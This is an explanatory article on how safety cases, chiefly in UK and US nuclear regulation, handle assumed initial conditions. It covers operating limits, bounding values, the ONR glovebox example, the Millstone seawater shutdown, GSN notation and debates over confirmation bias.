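# Assumed initial conditions in safety cases: when they must be justified and how they are kept true

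## What is an assumed initial condition in a safety case?

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. Companies write safety cases for systems such as nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and medical devices, and a regulator must often accept the case before the system may operate. A safety case can cover a whole site, one building, a modification to a building or a single activity inside it.

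An initial condition is a specific assumption about a system and its operation that an accident analysis starts from. To analyze what would happen if a cooling pipe broke in a reactor, for example, an engineer must first specify, as inputs, how much power the reactor was producing, how warm the cooling water was, which pumps were ready to start and how many people were on shift. Examples in the US Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014), a standard for the department's own nuclear sites, include a building that can withstand natural hazards and radioactive waste in a certified drum.

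### An argument of the form "if, then"

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear safety regulator, expects a safety case to connect its claims to evidence through arguments. *Safety cases*, ONR's 2026 guide for its inspectors, includes the example claim that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to radioactive release in normal operation and in the faults designers anticipate. The arguments are the reasoning behind the claim, and the evidence might be calculations, test results or operating experience. ONR also expects the case to include any limits on its validity, such as time periods, assumptions and other conditions.

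Those limits matter because the conclusion of a safety case is conditional. Write C1, C2, … Cn for the assumed conditions. What the analysis supports is then a statement of this form:

*If C1 and C2 and … and Cn all hold, then the risk is acceptable.*

Analysts can establish this statement at a desk, with physics, test data and statistics, but desk work can't show whether C3 holds at the plant on a particular night in February. If C3 is false, the plant is in a state nobody has analysed, which may or may not be dangerous. ONR writes in its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), that producing a safety case "does not by itself ensure the safety of an installation". People also have to carry out the requirements that come with it.

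Stronger assumptions make the safety argument easier to make but are harder to keep true. An analyst who assumes that a store holds almost no hazardous material will have little trouble showing that a fire there would be harmless, but the operators must then keep the store nearly empty for as long as the safety case is in force. Assuming a full store would make the argument harder but leave the operators with much less to do.

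### Four kinds of condition

It helps to sort conditions by who or what determines them, since that decides how they can go wrong.

Some assumed initial conditions are values the operator chooses, such as reactor power, the pressure in a vessel, or the inventory (the quantity of hazardous material in a room). The operator can keep such a condition true by not choosing a higher value than the one assumed. It fails when somebody miscounts, an instrument drifts, or pressure to produce more leads the operator to choose a higher value.

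Some assumed initial conditions concern **the state of equipment**, for example that a wall can withstand an earthquake or that a standby pump will start when needed. These conditions depend on design, construction and maintenance, not on a choice made on the day. A failure can stay hidden, because a seized standby pump looks much like a working one. Such conditions are often about how many items are available. ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, a guide of May 2026, gives the example of a plant that normally needs all four of its emergency feed pumps, but whose limits may allow three for a restricted period, perhaps 24 hours, during planned maintenance.

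Some assumed conditions concern what people do. An analyst may assume, for example, that operators will find and isolate a leak before a tank overflows. In its example of a leak, the Department of Energy says that engineers need flow-rate calculations to justify the time the operators have. Less obvious assumptions appear in estimates of the risk to an individual worker, which often depend on shift patterns and how long people spend in a given area. ONR wants formal control measures to reflect those assumptions too.

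Some assumed initial conditions describe the **surroundings**, such as floods, sea temperature, aircraft overhead and the chemical works next door. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and fuel plants. Its glossary for reviewers of fuel plants defines an external event as one that changes to the plant or its operation cannot make more or less likely (NRC, 2015). The operator can build for worse weather, watch the forecast or stop work, but cannot control the conditions themselves.

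These categories overlap. The amount of combustible material in a storeroom is a value the operator sets, but it stays low only if people keep removing the packaging. A pump's availability is a condition of the equipment, but it depends on a maintenance crew.

### Limits and controls

An operating limit is a mandatory bound on a condition. US power reactors have "technical specifications", UK nuclear sites have "operating rules" and US Department of Energy sites have "technical safety requirements", which are different names for much the same idea. The operating envelope is the set of states in which all the limits allow the system to run.

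It is safer to start an accident analysis from a bounding value, meaning one at least as unfavourable as any that the system's limits allow. For example, a reactor may usually run at 90% of its permitted power, but an analyst who starts the accident there leaves out higher powers that the operators are free to use. ONR expects bounding values in design basis analysis, the conservative analysis which shows that safety measures cope with a defined set of faults.

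A control is a means of keeping a condition within its limit or reducing the harm if an accident happens. An engineered control is a physical feature or device that works without relying on people to follow a procedure. NRC divides engineered controls into passive controls, which use only fixed physical features, and active controls, which use sensors, electrical components or moving parts. An administrative control is a rule, procedure, check or staffing requirement that people must carry out. In fire protection, a thick concrete wall between two rooms is a passive control. NRC counts fire detection and suppression systems as active engineered controls, and restrictions on combustible material and ignition sources as administrative controls. NRC also describes a hybrid, the augmented administrative control, in which a person must act and a device such as an alarm alerts that person to the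 need.

To credit a control is to count it in the analysis as working. If an analyst credits the sprinklers, the calculated fire is smaller, but the conclusion then also depends on the sprinklers working. Someone must keep them in working order and be able to show it. They show it through surveillance, which is scheduled measurement or inspection showing that an operating limit is being met. Under *Technical specifications*, the US rule for reactor licences in the Code of Federal Regulations, surveillance consists of tests, calibrations and inspections.

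### Plutonium canisters in a glovebox

ONR gives a small worked example that combines most of these ideas. It concerns a glovebox that holds canisters of plutonium. A glovebox is a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall, so that workers can handle dangerous material without touching or breathing it. The danger is criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which can give anyone nearby a lethal dose of radiation.

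A chain reaction sustains itself if the effective multiplication factor, or k-eff, is 1 or more, and dies out if it is less. K-eff is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. It depends on the mass of plutonium, but also on its shape, its density, nearby materials that slow neutrons down or reflect them back, and several other factors.

A worker at a glovebox can't measure k-eff directly, so analysts calculate a limit on the number of canisters in advance, and the worker can check that number. ONR recommends this kind of conversion, from a complicated physical limit to a simple count of a named type of container. The type matters because a count of canisters limits the mass of plutonium only on the further condition that no canister holds more than the analysts assumed.

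Now suppose the analysis shows that up to four canisters are safe and cannot show it for a fifth. One might expect the limit to be four. ONR instead sets three different numbers:

| Canisters in the glovebox | What the number means |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Limit for normal operation |
| 2 | Boundary that safety measures must protect |
| 3 | Past the protected boundary, but still within what the analysis shows to be safe |
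| 4 | Safety limit: the most that the analysis shows to be safe |
| 5 | Not shown to be safe |

With a working limit of four, one mistaken delivery would put the glovebox in a state that hasn't been analysed. With a working limit of one (ONR assumes that the job doesn't need several canisters at once), the same mistake leaves two in the box. Staff should treat this as a breach, but it is well inside the analysed region. Safety measures must then stop a third canister from entering. Even if they fail, the analysis covers up to four canisters, so it would take four surplus canisters to go from normal operation to an unanalysed state.

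The fifth canister might be harmless. ONR says that analysts cannot demonstrate its safety, which is a weaker claim than saying it would cause an accident. The safety limit is the furthest point at which the analysis can show that operation is safe. Actual danger begins somewhere beyond that limit, and the margin may be large or small.

ONR would normally give the highest grade of importance to the limit of one and to the limit that prevents several canisters from entering. The safety limit of four can have a lower grade, because workers work to the limit of one every day and would come near four only in extreme circumstances. The limits cannot always be spaced so widely. If analysis supports two canisters but not a third, the boundary for safety measures and the safety limit both fall at two, and the safety case has to show that enough layers of protection remain without a margin between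 them.

### The limit and the instruction

ONR asks licensees to keep limits separate from instructions, because a limit defines a condition while an instruction directs human actions. It gives the example of canisters in a glovebox, where a maximum of one canister is a limit and the procedure for moving canisters in and out is an instruction.

A worker can follow the procedure and still exceed the limit. Suppose the procedure tells a worker to check the log, confirm that the glovebox is empty and then bring in a canister. If the previous shift left a canister inside and forgot to record it, a worker who follows every step correctly will end up with two. A worker who skips the log breaks the procedure but still keeps the limit if the glovebox happens to be empty. A record of perfect compliance is therefore decent evidence about the number of canisters, but it isn't the same as counting them,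 which is surveillance.

The limit also doesn't specify how it should be kept. This could be done with a procedure, or with an entry port that locks whenever a canister is inside, which would replace an administrative control with an engineered one without changing the limit. For criticality, ONR recognises both engineered measures that detect or limit the amount of material and administrative controls such as checking the permitted amount before a transfer. Each item also needs its own kind of support. Physics supports the number four, but it can't show whether tired people at the end of a night shift will count correctly.

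### Seawater at Millstone

An assumed condition can also fail with nobody at fault. Millstone Unit 2, a reactor in Connecticut, takes its cooling water from Long Island Sound. In the summer of 2012, its licence limited that water to 75°F (about 24°C), but the Sound got warmer than the limit.

The NRC granted an emergency amendment that let the plant use an average of several water temperature readings. According to *Millstone Unit 2 UHS* (Ambrosini, 2012), an email from the NRC's senior resident inspector at the site, the water could reach 74.9°F and the plant would still be sure of meeting the 75°F limit. The water passed 74.9°F at 21:30 on August 11, so the operators had six hours to bring the reactor to hot standby, a shutdown state in which the plant stays hot. They began reducing power at 00:44 and stopped at 02:55, when the water had cooled enough, with the reactor at about 65% power.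 At 08:30 the 24-hour average reached 74.94°F, and they decided to complete the shutdown even if conditions improved. The reactor was in hot standby at 13:46.

A few days later, Ambrosini (2012) wrote in *UHS basis info* that the plant's accident analysis appeared to start from 77°F. If so, the arrangement resembled the glovebox, with the operators acting at 74.9°F, the licence limit at 75°F and the analysis starting from 77°F. But Ambrosini pointed out that engineers still had work to do before anyone could raise the limit. For example, heat exchangers with plugged tubes might be acceptable with water at 75°F but not at 77°F, so the acceptable water temperature could depend on the condition of the equipment. According to the Associated Press' *Connecticut’s nuclear plant can use warmer water*, the unit stayed shut for nearly two weeks, and the NRC later raised the limit to 80°F.

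The operators could not cool Long Island Sound, but they could keep the plant within its safety case by shutting down the reactor when the water was too warm. Raising the temperature limit, by contrast, required reasons to believe that the plant would be safe with warmer water. Any assumed condition, whether it concerns seawater, canisters, pumps or people, raises the same two questions of what supports it and what keeps it true.

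## Must a safety case justify the conditions it assumes?

A safety case needs some reason to believe the conditions it assumes, because people near the plant bear the risk whether or not those conditions hold. Engineers disagree about where that reason should come from and how much of it belongs in the case. An analyst can assume the worst value the rules permit and have the operator enforce that limit, provide evidence that the condition holds, as for any other claim, avoid relying on the condition, or state it openly and make the operator responsible for it.

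### What a false assumption does to the risk

Write C for an assumed condition. The total probability of harm is then:

*P(harm) = P(harm | C) × P(C) + P(harm | not C) × P(not C)*

Here P(harm | C) is the probability of harm while the condition holds, and P(not C) is the share of the time when it doesn't. An accident analysis that assumes C gives only P(harm | C). Calculating the total probability of harm also requires knowing how often C fails and how likely harm is when it does.

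Take an invented example. A chemical store may hold at most ten drums of solvent. While it keeps to that limit, the chance of a fatal fire is 1 in a million a year. With more drums a fire could reach the building next door, and the chance rises to 1 in 100 a year. If the store is over its limit 1% of the time, the total is:

*(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001*

The total risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the figure in the safety case. Nearly all of it comes from the three or four days a year when the store is too full. The safety case's figure can be this far off even if its fire analysis is correct. Sprinklers that cut the risk with ten drums in the store to zero would hardly change the total.

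If the owner wants the total to stay near 2 in a million, the store can be over its limit only about 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. A surplus drum left there for one twelve-hour night uses up almost fourteen years of that allowance. If the case depends on ten conditions like this one, and each fails 0.01% of the time on different days, the total rises to about 11 in a million. Increases like this are why the UK nuclear regulator expects risk figures to allow for failed assumptions.

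### Take the worst permitted value and enforce it

For the example store, the bounding value is ten drums, even if the store holds only four on a normal day. Analysts don't have to predict the operators' habits, and the analysis remains valid in a busy season as long as the store stays within the limit.

A bounding value can also save work. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (Safety Case Forum, 2015), a guide by UK nuclear operators, gives the example of a collection of sealed radioactive sources. An analyst can treat every source as if it were as radioactive as the strongest one, and the guide recommends this if it doesn't lead to onerous rules for the weak ones.

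Bounding values matter most near a "cliff edge", where a small change in a condition causes a different kind of accident. The Forum describes a radioactive liquid whose activity varies. At the top of the range, the liquid heats itself significantly, which makes possible accident sequences that an analyst using the average activity would not consider.

But ten drums is the worst case only if nobody brings in an eleventh, so a safety case that assumes the worst permitted value still has to justify it. It has to show what prevents an eleventh drum, rather than how many drums the store usually holds. That is normally easier, since a rack with ten spaces will still have ten next year, while habits change.

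### Support the condition with evidence

A safety case can also treat "the store holds at most ten drums" as a claim and support it with delivery records, counts and the design of the rack. In the invented example, the number of drums affects the total risk far more than the details of the fire do, so it would be strange to require calculations for the fire but no evidence for the number of drums.

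The required probabilities can be so small that they are hard to demonstrate by inspection. To show with 95% confidence that the store is over its limit less than 1% of the time, an inspector needs about 300 random checks without a single breach. To show that it is over the limit less than 0.01% of the time, the inspector needs about 30,000, which is 82 years of daily checks. A sensor that counts drums continuously would help, but then somebody has to show that it works. When the required probability is too small for records to support the claim, the support has to come from physical features such as the rack.

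Estimates without that kind of support can be badly wrong. Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics engineer at MIT, reports an example in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015). The assumed likelihood for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

### Give the condition no credit

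A more cautious analyst ignores the limit of ten and assumes the store is physically full, with perhaps sixty drums. In the formula, this means using P(harm | not C) as if C never held. If the risk is still acceptable, no miscount can undermine the case and nobody has to justify C. The US Department of Energy takes this approach to most administrative controls.

Leveson gives similar advice on assumptions. She recommends that engineers ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating the probability, and protect against the failure in some way if it could. Her example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where the builders designed the sea wall for likely events. She argues that a worst-case analysis would also have led them to design the plant to keep some power if water came over the wall.

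This approach can be expensive. With a risk of 1 in 100 a year, the owner of the invented store would have to build a thicker wall, move the drums elsewhere or give up the business, even if the staff never broke the limit. An analyst also cannot refuse credit to everything, because every analysis has to assume something, including which possible events to treat as impossible. Leveson accepts that engineers treat some events this way for practical reasons, such as the possibility of a meteorite hitting an aircraft.

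### State the condition and make the operator responsible

Finally, the author can write "this case applies only while the store holds at most ten drums" and leave the operator to keep within that limit. The best argument for this is that the operator often knows and controls things that the author doesn't. A company that sells the same pump to forty plants can't know how each crew will run it, and an honest condition is more useful to those crews than an invented justification. Adelard, which makes the safety-case software ASCE, advises that an explicit assumption can mark a point of uncertainty or a claim that another party deals with.

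The drawback is that the case can be correct without showing how safe the system is. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at the University of York, gave an example in a reply to Leveson (2014) in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list. Rae wrote that if his car is very safe below 40 mph but everyone always drives it at 50, at some point he has to stop insisting it is safe.

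In the formula, the manufacturer supplies P(harm | C) and the operator must supply P(not C). Someone has to combine the two, and no one will if each party believes the other has done it.

The operator must also be able to keep the condition true. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications run on another company's model. That company may update the model outside the application owner's control, so the owner can't promise that the version in use is the one somebody tested. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe an automatic emergency brake that has to act faster than a human can react, so making the driver responsible for stepping in would achieve nothing.

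### How argument notations handle assumptions

Many authors draw their safety cases as diagrams, and the most developed rules for assumptions come from the notations they use. Researchers at the University of York created one such notation, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) sets out its current rules in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

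In a GSN diagram, rectangles contain claims, which the standard calls goals, and circles refer to items of evidence. Three other elements supply background:

| Element | Definition in the standard | How far it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | A reference to contextual information, or a statement | The claim or reasoning step it is attached to, and the whole argument below |
| Assumption | "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement" | The same |
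| Justification | A statement of rationale | Only the claim or reasoning step it is attached to |

One of SCSC's examples is an argument that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated all hazards. An oval attached to the argument contains the assumption that they have identified all credible hazards. Everything below it in the argument depends on this assumption, which has no supporting evidence.

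In GSN, a justification explains why the author chose a claim or a line of reasoning, for example because an industry standard permits it. Despite its name, it doesn't support an assumption. An assumption, drawn as an oval, marks a point where the author has decided to stop the argument. The rules don't allow it to be linked to evidence, so an author who wants to support it has to redraw it as a goal. If the evidence isn't ready yet, the author can add a hollow diamond to the goal to show that the work is unfinished.

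SCSC translates GSN into a shared data model for safety arguments, in which an assumption becomes a claim labelled "assumed". An assumption is therefore an ordinary claim that somebody has chosen not to argue for. GSN makes that choice visible, but the reader has to decide whether it was a good one.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method is stricter. Its central tool is the defeater, a recorded reason to doubt some part of the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe that a conclusion is false, from an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt it. For the store, "an inspector counted fourteen drums in March" would be a rebutting defeater, and "the person who counts the drums earns a bonus for throughput" would be an undercutting one. The paper lists wrong assumptions as a source of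 doubt.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case under Assurance 2.0 is incomplete until the team has either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. An author can still leave a condition unsupported, but only after recording that it might be false and that the team accepts this doubt.

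### Where justification can stop

One objection to demanding support for assumptions is that the demand never ends. The claim about the drums depends on a log, the log's accuracy depends on a clerk, the clerk's accuracy depends on training, and somebody has to vouch for the training.

In practice, engineers stop breaking a claim down when it is simple enough to check directly. SCSC's standard follows an argument about an industrial press down to the claim that a safety cage surrounds the drive belts, which an inspection report can confirm. When the evidence falls short, the standard tells the author to weaken the claim and revisit every higher claim that depended on it. A lack of evidence therefore doesn't have to invalidate the case, though it may weaken the conclusion.

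The formula also helps to decide how far to justify each condition. The possibility that a condition C fails adds P(harm | not C) × P(not C) to the total risk. Suppose the safety case for the invented store also assumes that staff keep the door closed. If an open door raises the risk from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, leaving it open all year would only double the total. A sentence or two of support is enough for the door, while the drum limit deserves a physical barrier and regular counts. The regress is a good argument against justifying every condition to the same depth, but it is no reason to neglect the few that account for most of the risk.

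To rank conditions this way, an analyst needs a figure for P(harm | not C), but the analysis may not cover what happens when C fails. The analyst can assume the worst, that harm is certain whenever C fails. C must then fail no more than about one millionth of the time, which hardly anyone could demonstrate for a condition that people maintain.

Leveson distrusts this sort of ranking for another reason. She writes that accident investigators commonly find that engineers had identified the hazard but dismissed it as too unlikely. She would instead use only two categories, possible and impossible, and keep checking every assumption whose failure is possible. That seems a sound rule for deciding what to monitor, because periodic checks are cheap. It helps less in deciding what to build. Leveson accepts that not every possible failure calls for costly controls, so someone still has to judge which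 ones do.

### When worst cases pile up

Taking the worst value for every input can produce absurd results. The Safety Case Forum gives the example of an airborne release of radioactive material, where the dose to a worker depends on the inventory, the fraction released and the effect of cleaning the air. If an analyst makes each of these ten times worse than the best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate. If each value has a 5% chance of being that bad, and the three are independent, the chance that all three are that bad together is 1 in 8,000.

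The Forum's examples come from real plants. In one, analysts overestimated the radiation from nuclear fuel on a ramp, and the plant installed an interlock to keep people out while fuel was there. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trip the interlock or to be a safety concern.

In another example, specialists could not prove that packages in a store would stay intact if the ventilation failed. The safety assessors worked for weeks on the assumption that the packages would overheat, and ended up demanding an extra fan, a separate generator and a new emergency instruction to be practised every year. A more careful calculation, which included heat loss by conduction, then showed that no release could reasonably occur.

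Too much caution can add risk as well as cost. Equipment installed to guard against an unrealistic accident still needs maintenance, which may expose workers to radiation. A complicated safety case can also delay the dismantling of an old plant, leaving the hazard in place for longer. The Forum concludes that excessive caution, like insufficient caution, can be "the enemy of safety". It wants the overall result to be conservative, but does not require every input to be.

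This is a strong objection to combining pessimistic guesses about physics, but a weaker one to assuming the worst permitted values, because a permitted value needn't be rare. An operator may keep ten drums in the store every day of the year, and a manager under production pressure may push several conditions to their limits in the same week. The Forum itself notes that the UK regulator's principles for design basis analysis used the word "worst" only for the worst normally permitted combination of equipment out of service. For accident consequences, the principles called for conservative values. This suggests that analysts should assume the worst permitted values for conditions people can choose, and make reasonably cautious estimates of physical behaviour.

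### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

People can justify an assumption badly, and Leveson thinks safety cases encourage this. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses "safety case" to mean an argument that a system is safe. In the 2014 thread, Leveson wrote that both the people who construct such arguments and those who review them suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for one's own view and overlook evidence against it. Someone writing a case for the drum store has good reason to look for evidence about fire resistance, but little reason to ask about the day when somebody stacked fourteen drums. This kind of weakness is easy to miss in an assumption, because nobody expects evidence there.

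Critics usually cite the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the official reviewer, Charles Haddon-Cave, who found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. He wanted people to remember that safety cases are "about managing risk, not assuming safety". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the wider problem as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it so.

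Some supporters of safety cases accept much of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom contributed to the GSN standard, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult and may be impossible.

White (2014), who had written several safety cases, sees less danger. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, White replied that authors do set out to show that a system is safe, but can only make claims that the evidence supports. That is a fair answer for claims backed by evidence, but it doesn't cover assumptions, which authors make without evidence.

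Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator sets specific rules or procedures. She argued that a company that must follow a set process doesn't get to select which information the regulator sees. But a rule also has assumed conditions, because it was written with certain kinds of equipment and uses in mind. Rae pointed out in the same thread that somebody still has to ask whether the rule suits the case at hand, and wrote that prescription has no mechanism for recording the answer. Peter Wilkinson, a former regulator of offshore oil platforms in the UK, made a similar point in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, observing that prescriptive rules also amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe.

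Another remedy is to make use of the bias. The software company BlackBerry QNX asks the engineers who prepare its cases to argue that the system is unsafe and to record every doubt, and then tries to eliminate the doubts one by one. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* praises the results, but the company is assessing its own method. Rae suggested experiments to test whether an explicit argument helps or hinders reviewers in finding weaknesses.

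There is also little evidence about whole systems of regulation. Leveson noted that civil aviation has one of the best accident records and relies on prescriptive rules. Rae replied that industries differ in so many other ways that it is hard to establish which is safer, let alone why. Leveson also stated in 2011 that offshore oil had seen much higher accident rates under safety cases. Wilkinson disputed this and could find no source for it. He cited a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that the UK's safety case rules improved the identification and control of hazards, but he agreed with Leveson that there had been few rigorous studies.

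Wilkinson's main answer to confirmation bias is a regulator who challenges the case rigorously, as he said UK and Australian regulators do offshore. This is probably the most useful answer for assumptions, because an outsider has no stake in leaving them unquestioned, but it takes many inspectors. By Leveson's count in 2014, the UK had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had about 100 staff checking 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, which leaves each inspector little time to ask how assumed conditions are kept true.

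## How does the UK nuclear regulator treat assumed conditions?

ONR expects a nuclear safety case to give the basis for its key assumptions and to show how far the conclusion depends on them. The site licence then legally obliges the operator to stay within the limits that follow. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence and has discretion over their content, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026).

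### From the licence to the control room

Licence Condition 23 requires an operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The case must identify "the conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety", which the licence calls operating rules, and the operator must comply with them at all times. ONR's *LC 23* (2024), a guide for inspectors, gives the full wording.

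Licence Condition 24 requires the operator's written instructions to include any needed to implement the operating rules, as Trimble (2004), who was a principal inspector at ONR's predecessor, explains in *Control of Operations in the Nuclear Industry*. Licence Condition 27 forbids running a plant unless suitable safety mechanisms are connected and in good working order. For example, if a rule limits a tank to 70°C, Condition 24 requires an instruction on when to read the thermometer and what to do as the temperature rises, while Condition 27 requires the emergency cooling to work.

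ONR applies Condition 23 to every limit and condition in the safety case, explicit or implicit, whether or not it is labelled an operating rule. ONR decides on enforcement from the circumstances of a breach, regardless of the label. If labels mattered, an operator could leave an awkward assumption in an appendix and treat it as background. But staff can't comply with an assumption they don't know about, so it is important to find the implicit ones and write them down.

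ONR interprets "at all times" in light of what is reasonably practicable, and accepts that it may sometimes mean one check per shift. A check every twelve hours would be far too little on its own for the chemical store in the previous section, which could exceed its limit for only 53 minutes a year.

Operators must act if they cannot show that they are within the rules, even if nobody has found a breach. ONR expects them to bring the plant to a safer state without delay and return it to service only once they have shown that doing so is safe. The qualified staff who supervise operations must also report any sign that safety may be affected, including doubts about the safety case.

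### Starting from the worst state the rules permit

ONR's Safety Assessment Principles are the criteria its inspectors use to judge safety cases. In the 2026 draft, ONR expects design basis analysis to start from the most onerous operating state that the operating rules permit. It expects analysts to combine that state with the worst permitted set of equipment out of service for maintenance, the worst single failure in the safety measures, and any further failures that the fault causes.

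The plant in the earlier example has four emergency feed pumps, and its rules allow one to be out for maintenance. The analysts therefore start with three pumps and assume that the fault disables one and another fails to start. That leaves one pump, which in this example is enough to cool the reactor. If the rules allowed two pumps to be out, the same assumptions would leave none. The operator would then have to forbid that arrangement, install another pump or justify an exception, perhaps for a few hours at reduced power.

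The rules and the analysis therefore depend on each other. Analysts need a proposed limit before they can do the calculation, which then shows whether the limit is acceptable. Trimble (2006), in *Summary of the Current UK Position on Decommissioning Safety Cases*, points out that an operator may accept a tighter constraint on the plant to keep the analysis simple. An operator who wants more freedom needs more detailed analysis.

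ONR also expects analysts to show that no cliff edge lies close to an assumed value. This gives some protection if a limit is breached slightly, but not if it is breached by a large amount. ONR accepts less pessimistic assumptions for rare faults. The analysis can leave out most faults that are expected to occur less than about once in 100,000 years.

ONR had not published the final 2026 principles by early December. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gave December 2026 as the target for publication. ONR (2026) also intends to update its numerical risk framework once a government panel has reported on how much nuclear risk is tolerable, so the figures may change again. The expectation about the starting state is less likely to change because it dates back to at least 2006, when Trimble described an analysis that assumed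 the worst permitted plant states.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers the analysis and the limits in separate guides. SSG-2, on the analysis of faults, describes several ways to choose starting conditions. Analysts can set them all conservatively, much as ONR expects, or use realistic models, give some conditions a range of likely values, and calculate the uncertainty in the result. The realistic method avoids combining many worst-case assumptions, but if the range comes from past operating records, the analysis depends on operators' habits in a way that an analysis using bounding values does not.

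SSG-70, on operating limits and procedures, is closer to what operators use each day. ONR calls it a useful baseline for nuclear power plants but advises caution elsewhere, because the rules other facilities need vary so much. For example, what Trimble calls a feedstock rule limits the material that may enter a nuclear chemical plant. Trimble concedes that this doesn't quite fit the IAEA's scheme, in which rules mark the stages of a developing fault, but it is still an operating rule because the whole analysis assumes that the plant is processing that material rather than something more dangerous.

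### Rules that capture assumptions

In its guide on operating rules, ONR describes six types, which can overlap:

| Type | What the rule sets | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parametric | A boundary on something measurable | Maximum temperature |
| Operational | The equipment, plant layout or staff required | Minimum number of people on shift |
| Protective | The point at which a safety measure acts | Trip setting of an automatic shutdown system |
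| Time-based | How often, or for how long | Time allowed with a pump out of service |
| Theoretical | The point at which a physical effect begins | Melting of the metal around the fuel |
| Capturing underlying assumptions | Something the analysis takes for granted | How often staff carry out a task |

Rules that capture underlying assumptions cover conditions that no instrument on the plant would reveal. For example, an analyst might assume that a crane lifts fuel 50 times a year. If the plant makes 100 lifts, the expected number of dropped loads doubles, even if every lift is as careful as before and nobody breaks a temperature limit or skips a step in a procedure. Only the number of lifts shows the problem, so somebody has to count them and know when to stop.

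Assumptions about where people spend their time raise the same problem, so ONR wants formal controls to reflect these assumptions and risk figures to allow for their failure.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. An accident that would kill anyone in a certain room has a probability of 1 in 50,000 a year. The safety case assumes that one worker spends 350 hours a year there, or 4% of the time, so the worker's risk is:

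*0.00002 × 0.04 = 0.8 in a million per year*

If there is a one in five chance that the control on working hours fails and the worker is in the room full time (about 20% of the year), the average occupancy is (0.8 × 4%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 7.2%, and the risk rises to 1.4 in a million.

The difference matters because ONR tells inspectors not to seek further improvements when an individual's risk of death from accidents is below 1 in a million a year, provided the estimate is credible. The estimated risk for the room is below that level only if the failure is left out, so an unsupported assumption about occupancy could keep an inspector from asking why the room has no lock or timer.

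Probabilistic safety analysis estimates how likely accidents are and what their consequences would be. ONR expects analysts to identify and justify every assumption in it and to test how much the results depend on each one. This comes close to directly stating ONR's view that a safety case must justify its assumed conditions, in more depth where the risk is higher.

### Writing a rule that people can follow

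ONR wants a clear trail, sometimes called a "golden thread", from the safety case to each rule. An operator should be able to trace a limit posted in the control room to the fault it guards against. Inspectors also look for rules that managers have added without support from the safety case, and challenge any that serve commercial targets. ONR recommends a short commentary with each rule that explains why it exists and what could happen if someone breaks it.

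A rule should also use quantities that operators can measure, like the number of canisters in the glovebox. If a reactor's analysis depends on the heat flow at the surface of the fuel cladding, ONR wants the rule, where possible, to limit pressures and temperatures instead. The safety case then has to show that staying within those limits controls the heat flow. This adds another assumption to justify, and ONR regards it as best practice to avoid substitute measurements altogether.

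Trimble saw no point in a rule that staff can check only by calculation after the event. ONR now accepts such checks if the safety case justifies them, though it prefers continuous monitoring. For example, engineers can use recent operating data to calculate the gas pressure inside fuel pins. Checking after the event seems reasonable for a condition that changes slowly, because the calculation can still show a problem in time to act.

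A rule's wording should leave no doubt about whether a breach has occurred, so ONR warns against words such as "approximately". But Trimble notes that if the wording is too tight, staff may keep breaking the letter of the rule without affecting safety. ONR also expects evidence that people can do what a rule requires in the time available, and it prefers one simple limit covering several faults to several slightly different ones.

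Rules also need a margin, as in the glovebox. Trimble likens the region the analysis shows is safe to the ground behind a fence at the top of a slope. Operators should work back from the fence, at a distance set by the largest change a foreseeable fault could cause.

ONR asks for margins that prevent operators from unknowingly breaching a limit, including allowances for instrument drift and for delays between measurements. Suppose analysis shows that a tank is safe up to 80°C. In the fastest foreseeable fault, the liquid heats up by 2°C a minute, and the emergency cooling takes five minutes to work. The operating limit can then be no higher than 70°C. If the thermometer can read 3°C too low, the limit has to drop to 67°C. Otherwise, the thermometer could read 69°C when the tank was at 72°C, and the operators would have no way of knowing they were in breach.

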